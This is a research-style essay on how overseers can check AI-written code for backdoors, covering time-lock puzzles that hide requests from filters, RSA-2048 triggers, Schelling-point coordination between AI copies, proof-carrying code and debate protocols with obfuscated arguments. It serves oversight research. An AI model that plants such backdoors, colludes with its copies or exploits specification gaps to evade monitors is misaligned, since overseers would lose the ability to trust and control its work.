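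The trace would still show how the verification key got into the program. If the AI copied the key from a web page or a message, the trace includes the source. If the AI recited it from memory, no one had to send it the key during the work, but the overseer can search the training data for it. Legitimate programs also contain verification keys, such as the one a phone uses to check its updates, so the overseer needs a list of the parties the program is supposed to trust and can reject any key that doesn't belong to one of them.

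An AI could write a backdoor without knowing the input that triggers it. For example, a program could misbehave when someone enters the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testing can't trigger this backdoor today, however many inputs the overseer tries. The AI only has to wait until computers become powerful enough for someone to find the factors.

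Here the trace contains no $s$, but it shows the AI adding the condition. If the code is readable, the overseer can spot the condition without the trace, because multiplying two numbers and comparing the product with RSA-2048 has no legitimate purpose in a login routine. The AI could hide the condition by obfuscating the program, but it would first have to write an unobfuscated version, which the trace would contain.

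Anyone who notices an ordinary bug, such as a wrong comparison sign, can use it without a key. That includes the overseer's testers, and the cryptographic theorems don't protect the bug from them. But it has an advantage for an AI, which doesn't need to obtain, keep or compute anything to use it.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that capable agents may also be able to coordinate without a secret key by relying on what each expects the other to find obvious. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same password in 18 of 50 conversations. If one copy used it as the passcode for a program, a second copy could try it first without a note or message from the first. The trace of the first copy's work would contain the password but no sign of an arrangement between them. The overseer could still guess the password by asking a third copy.

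## Can a weaker overseer check what it sees, or demand code that explains itself?

Suppose an overseer has a complete and honest record of how an AI wrote a program, and knows how to read it. Replaying the record takes about as much computing power as the AI used, and an overseer responsible for thousands of AIs may have only a small part of that. The overseer could instead stop searching for backdoors and refuse any program that the AI can't justify in a form that takes little computing power to check.

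### Filters that run faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study a simple weaker overseer, a filter that reads the prompts sent to a language model and blocks those that would lead to harmful answers. The filter has to use less computing than the model. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that somebody would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

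Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $t$ times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. The maker has a shortcut. Take $n=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. A solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 16. Someone who knows that $77=7\times11$ computes $6\times10=60$, finds that $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and gets $2^4=16$ at once. With large primes and a $t$ of one trillion, the solver needs a trillion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

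An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request with the solution to a time-lock puzzle, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model in the proof extracts the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and obeys it. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model of this kind such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

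If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result holds for every polynomial-time filter, even one that takes longer to run than the model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. If the model instead has a public key that the attacker can use, the result still holds for every such filter, but the proof assumes public-key encryption.

Code is an AI output, so the closest result to code auditing concerns filters that read the model's answers. These filters may use more computing than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. The proof describes a model whose answers look harmless to every such filter, because the harm depends on the solution to a puzzle that takes far too long to solve. An imaginary judge, representing how events turn out in the world, knows the solution, but the filter can't consult it. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business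 plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, in which the attackers took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed only of theoretical interest.

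### Does access to the internals help?

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's internals (its architecture and weights) cannot make it safe. The filters in their theorems can query the model during training but can't fully inspect it when they judge a prompt. The paper suggests that access to the internals could get around this limit, but it doesn't prove that a filter with such access would succeed.

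Access to the weights alone might not be enough. The model in the main theorem contains no secret, only a method for extracting puzzles and solving them, so a fast filter with a full copy would still need a trillion squarings to learn what a particular prompt hides. But someone who could read the copy might notice the puzzle-solving routine and reject the model altogether.

A record of the computation would help more. Once this model has solved the puzzle, the record would contain the hidden request in plain form, and an overseer could read it without doing any squaring. In the theorem about answers, the model makes the puzzle itself, so the record would contain both the primes and the harmful message. A weaker overseer would still have to find the right entry. A trillion squarings produce a trillion intermediate results, and an overseer who can read only 1% of the record will probably miss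 an entry that appears once.

### Refusing what the AI can't explain

An overseer who rejects all unexplained code doesn't have to detect backdoors. Under the theorems about backdoors, nobody can tell certain clean programs from backdoored ones, but this can't lead the overseer to accept a backdoor if it rejects both, though it also loses the clean programs.

Christiano pointed out that an overseer who demands explanations can't distinguish an output that needs no explanation from one whose explanation the AI is withholding. Suppose a program waits 37 milliseconds before it retries a failed login. The AI may have picked 37 for no reason, or because that delay helps an attacker in some way the overseer hasn't thought of. In both cases the AI can say there is nothing to explain. Christiano also noted that overseers can't sort actions into those they understand and those they don't. Any action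 has some consequences they understand and many they don't, and they can't rule out consequences they have failed to notice.

A narrower rule, such as "no unexplained constants", avoids some of this by fixing in advance what needs an explanation. Under this rule, every constant in the program must come from a short public formula, from random numbers that the overseer supplied, or from a list of approved keys and data. The rule blocks a stranger's verification key and a passcode's hash that the program's author presents as random. It would also have blocked the unexplained points of Dual EC. An honest author of the recovery program loses very little, because the overseer can supply the random constant.

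The rule is harder on other honest authors. A sorting program may switch to a simpler method for lists shorter than some length that its author found by experiment. The 1999 video game Quake III Arena computed inverse square roots quickly using the constant 0x5f3759df, with no explanation in the source code. Mathematicians later found that the constant was close to the best choice, but under the rule the overseer would have rejected the game. A trained neural network would fail completely, since it consists of millions or billions of constants that no short formula produces. To admit one, the overseer would have to accept the training procedure, data and random numbers as the explanation, and then spend the compute to rerun the training.

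The rule also lets some bad programs through. A backdoor that opens for anyone who enters the factors of RSA-2048 uses a published number with a known origin, so the overseer would have to ask what the number is for as well as where it came from. The rule wouldn't catch a wrong comparison sign either, because that error doesn't involve a constant.

### A proof as the explanation

The overseer can instead ask the AI to explain why the whole program behaves as it should, in a form that lets a simple checker confirm that no step is missing. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced this idea, called proof-carrying code, in 1996 so that operating systems could safely run small programs from strangers inside the kernel. Each program comes with a formal proof that, for example, it reads only the memory it is allowed to read. The operating system checks the proof mechanically, so it doesn't need to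 trust the program's author. Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is routine, which suits an overseer with less computing power than the AI.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, give a small example from banking software. A new account should start with a balance of zero. As a formal specification, this says that for every account number $i$ and every ledger $L$,

$$\text{exists}(i,L)=\text{false}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{balance}(i,\,\text{create}(i,L))=0.$$

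Suppose "create" puts the pair $(i,0)$ at the front of the ledger, and "balance" returns the amount in the first pair with a matching account number. After "create" runs, the first pair is $(i,0)$, and its account number matches, so "balance" returns 0. This two-step proof doesn't depend on the value of $i$, so it covers every account number, whereas a test covers only one.

Now suppose the AI changes the program so that an account starts with a million dollars if its number hashes to a stored constant $c$. Testing won't find this. But to prove the specification, the AI would have to show that no account number hashes to $c$. If the AI made $c$ by hashing an account number, this claim is false and has no valid proof. If $c$ is instead 256 random bits and account numbers have at most 128 bits, the claim is almost certainly true, but nobody knows a feasible way to prove it. The AI therefore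 can't supply a proof for either version, and the overseer doesn't need to know which one it has. An honest AI can get its program accepted by deleting the check.

The overseer also doesn't need to know whether the AI wrote the wrong comparison sign by mistake or planted it. If an attacker could use it to read past the end of a list, no proof exists that the program stays within its lists, so the overseer can reject the program.

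### What AI systems can verify

Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. AI systems now do much of this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic proof checker, 44% in a verification system for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the proof. On the easier task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

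Most of these tasks involve a single function. Ye and colleagues tested coding agents on 43 larger projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent wrote and proved everything in 27 of them. In ten projects, none of the four AI models tested did so. On the hardest projects, agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building shared lemmas, and a change to one function often broke proofs elsewhere. Agents that were free to write their own code sometimes chose a simpler algorithm because it was easier to prove correct. An overseer might welcome that, even if the simpler program ran more slowly.

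The largest result concerns code that people wrote. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. But they didn't have to read the proofs, because a program checks them.

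Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it would also rule out a forbidden behaviour that a dishonest compiler had inserted. It also covers a sandbox in which users can run any unverified program. Such a program can print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it receives already open. An overseer with a kernel like this could run some unverified AI-written programs and still limit the damage.

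### Nothing outside the specification

The bank's specification describes only the new account. A program could create that account with a balance of zero, empty everyone else's, and still satisfy the specification. To rule this out, someone has to think of adding a second specification, which says that creating one account leaves the others unchanged.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote a collection of security software for which an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims. The paper also describes a problem that the proof missed because nobody had specified the relevant property. It attributes the software's reliability to the combination of proofs and other checks, including 1,600 tests.

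The xv6 theorem has gaps of this kind too, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich list them. It specifies which outputs are legal but doesn't require the system to produce any, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. They ran the system to check that it works. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one process can't learn another's data, so a kernel that deliberately leaked data this way might pass. Finally, it assumes that a mathematical model of the processor is accurate, and the project found a bug in the official model.

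Errors in specifications are hard to spot. People had reviewed every specification in Vero, but several errors remained until agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. Ye and colleagues also had to guard the checker against cheating. Their system rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions and looks for tricks that make the computer run code other than the code in the proof.

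An overseer who demands proofs therefore has to audit the specification instead of the program. If the AI also writes the specification, it can leave a gap on purpose. Some requirements can't be written as a specification, such as that a payment system be well designed or that a loan model treat its applicants fairly.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An AI that can't formally prove its program is good can still argue for it in ordinary language, but the argument may be too long for the overseer to follow. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI should attack the argument, so that a person has to judge only a small part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one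 function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up.

This works only if the critic can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which both sides knew was wrong although neither could say where the error was.

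Their simplest example uses RSA-2048 again. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split that claim into two parts, that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The opponent knows that at least one part is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. The dishonest debater can then likewise claim that the proof that the quick test is reliable contains an error, without saying where.

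The judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and checking a few steps seldom settles which debater is right. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't identify a dishonest argument by its length either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of the physics questions, and each already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. They concluded that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to hold despite a few. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate needs before it can support a case for an AI's safety.

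An overseer can avoid the problem by making the AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). For code, the AI would have to document every piece thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because the point of debate was to examine only a small part of the full argument.

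### Putting a probability on each claim

In their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into $q$ subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. After $d$ rounds, a person judges the final claim. Apart from a reward for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate, the prover gains points only when it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

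Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 6 points. A prover therefore gains little from a flaw it can't locate.

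The theorem has two halves. An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does, for nearly all questions. The number $\rho$ measures stability, and a smaller value means a more robust argument. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

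$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computing. A prover that lies more often therefore earns less. The estimator's work is comparable to the prover's if each claim has only a few parts. It contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, if two thirds of published studies say that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they lost their majority. Here $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error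 in each can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong, so $\rho$ is 100. (The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability differently. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.)

The claim that a program has no backdoor resembles the conclusion with 100 subclaims, because one bad line is enough to make it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could support its code with many overlapping tests, so that its argument doesn't depend on any single test. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but tests don't find a backdoor that needs a key. If an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its code, just as it rejects a dishonest prover's.

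The guarantee also covers only average accuracy over many questions. Under the theorem's conditions, training that reaches the intended equilibrium produces an AI that answers nearly all questions correctly, but an AI could plant a backdoor in one program out of a million and barely lower its average.

The human judge of the debate can be much weaker than the AIs, but the estimator can't be much weaker than the prover. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that the two AIs should be similar and that the estimator should see the prover's thoughts or its context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. In the same discussion, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had raised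 the difficulty of telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always stay safe without doing this by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The first attempt to train AIs in this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning teaches the models. They don't think the failure refutes the theory, or that small models alone explain it. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

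Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require the AI to give machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. The AI would debate only the claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.
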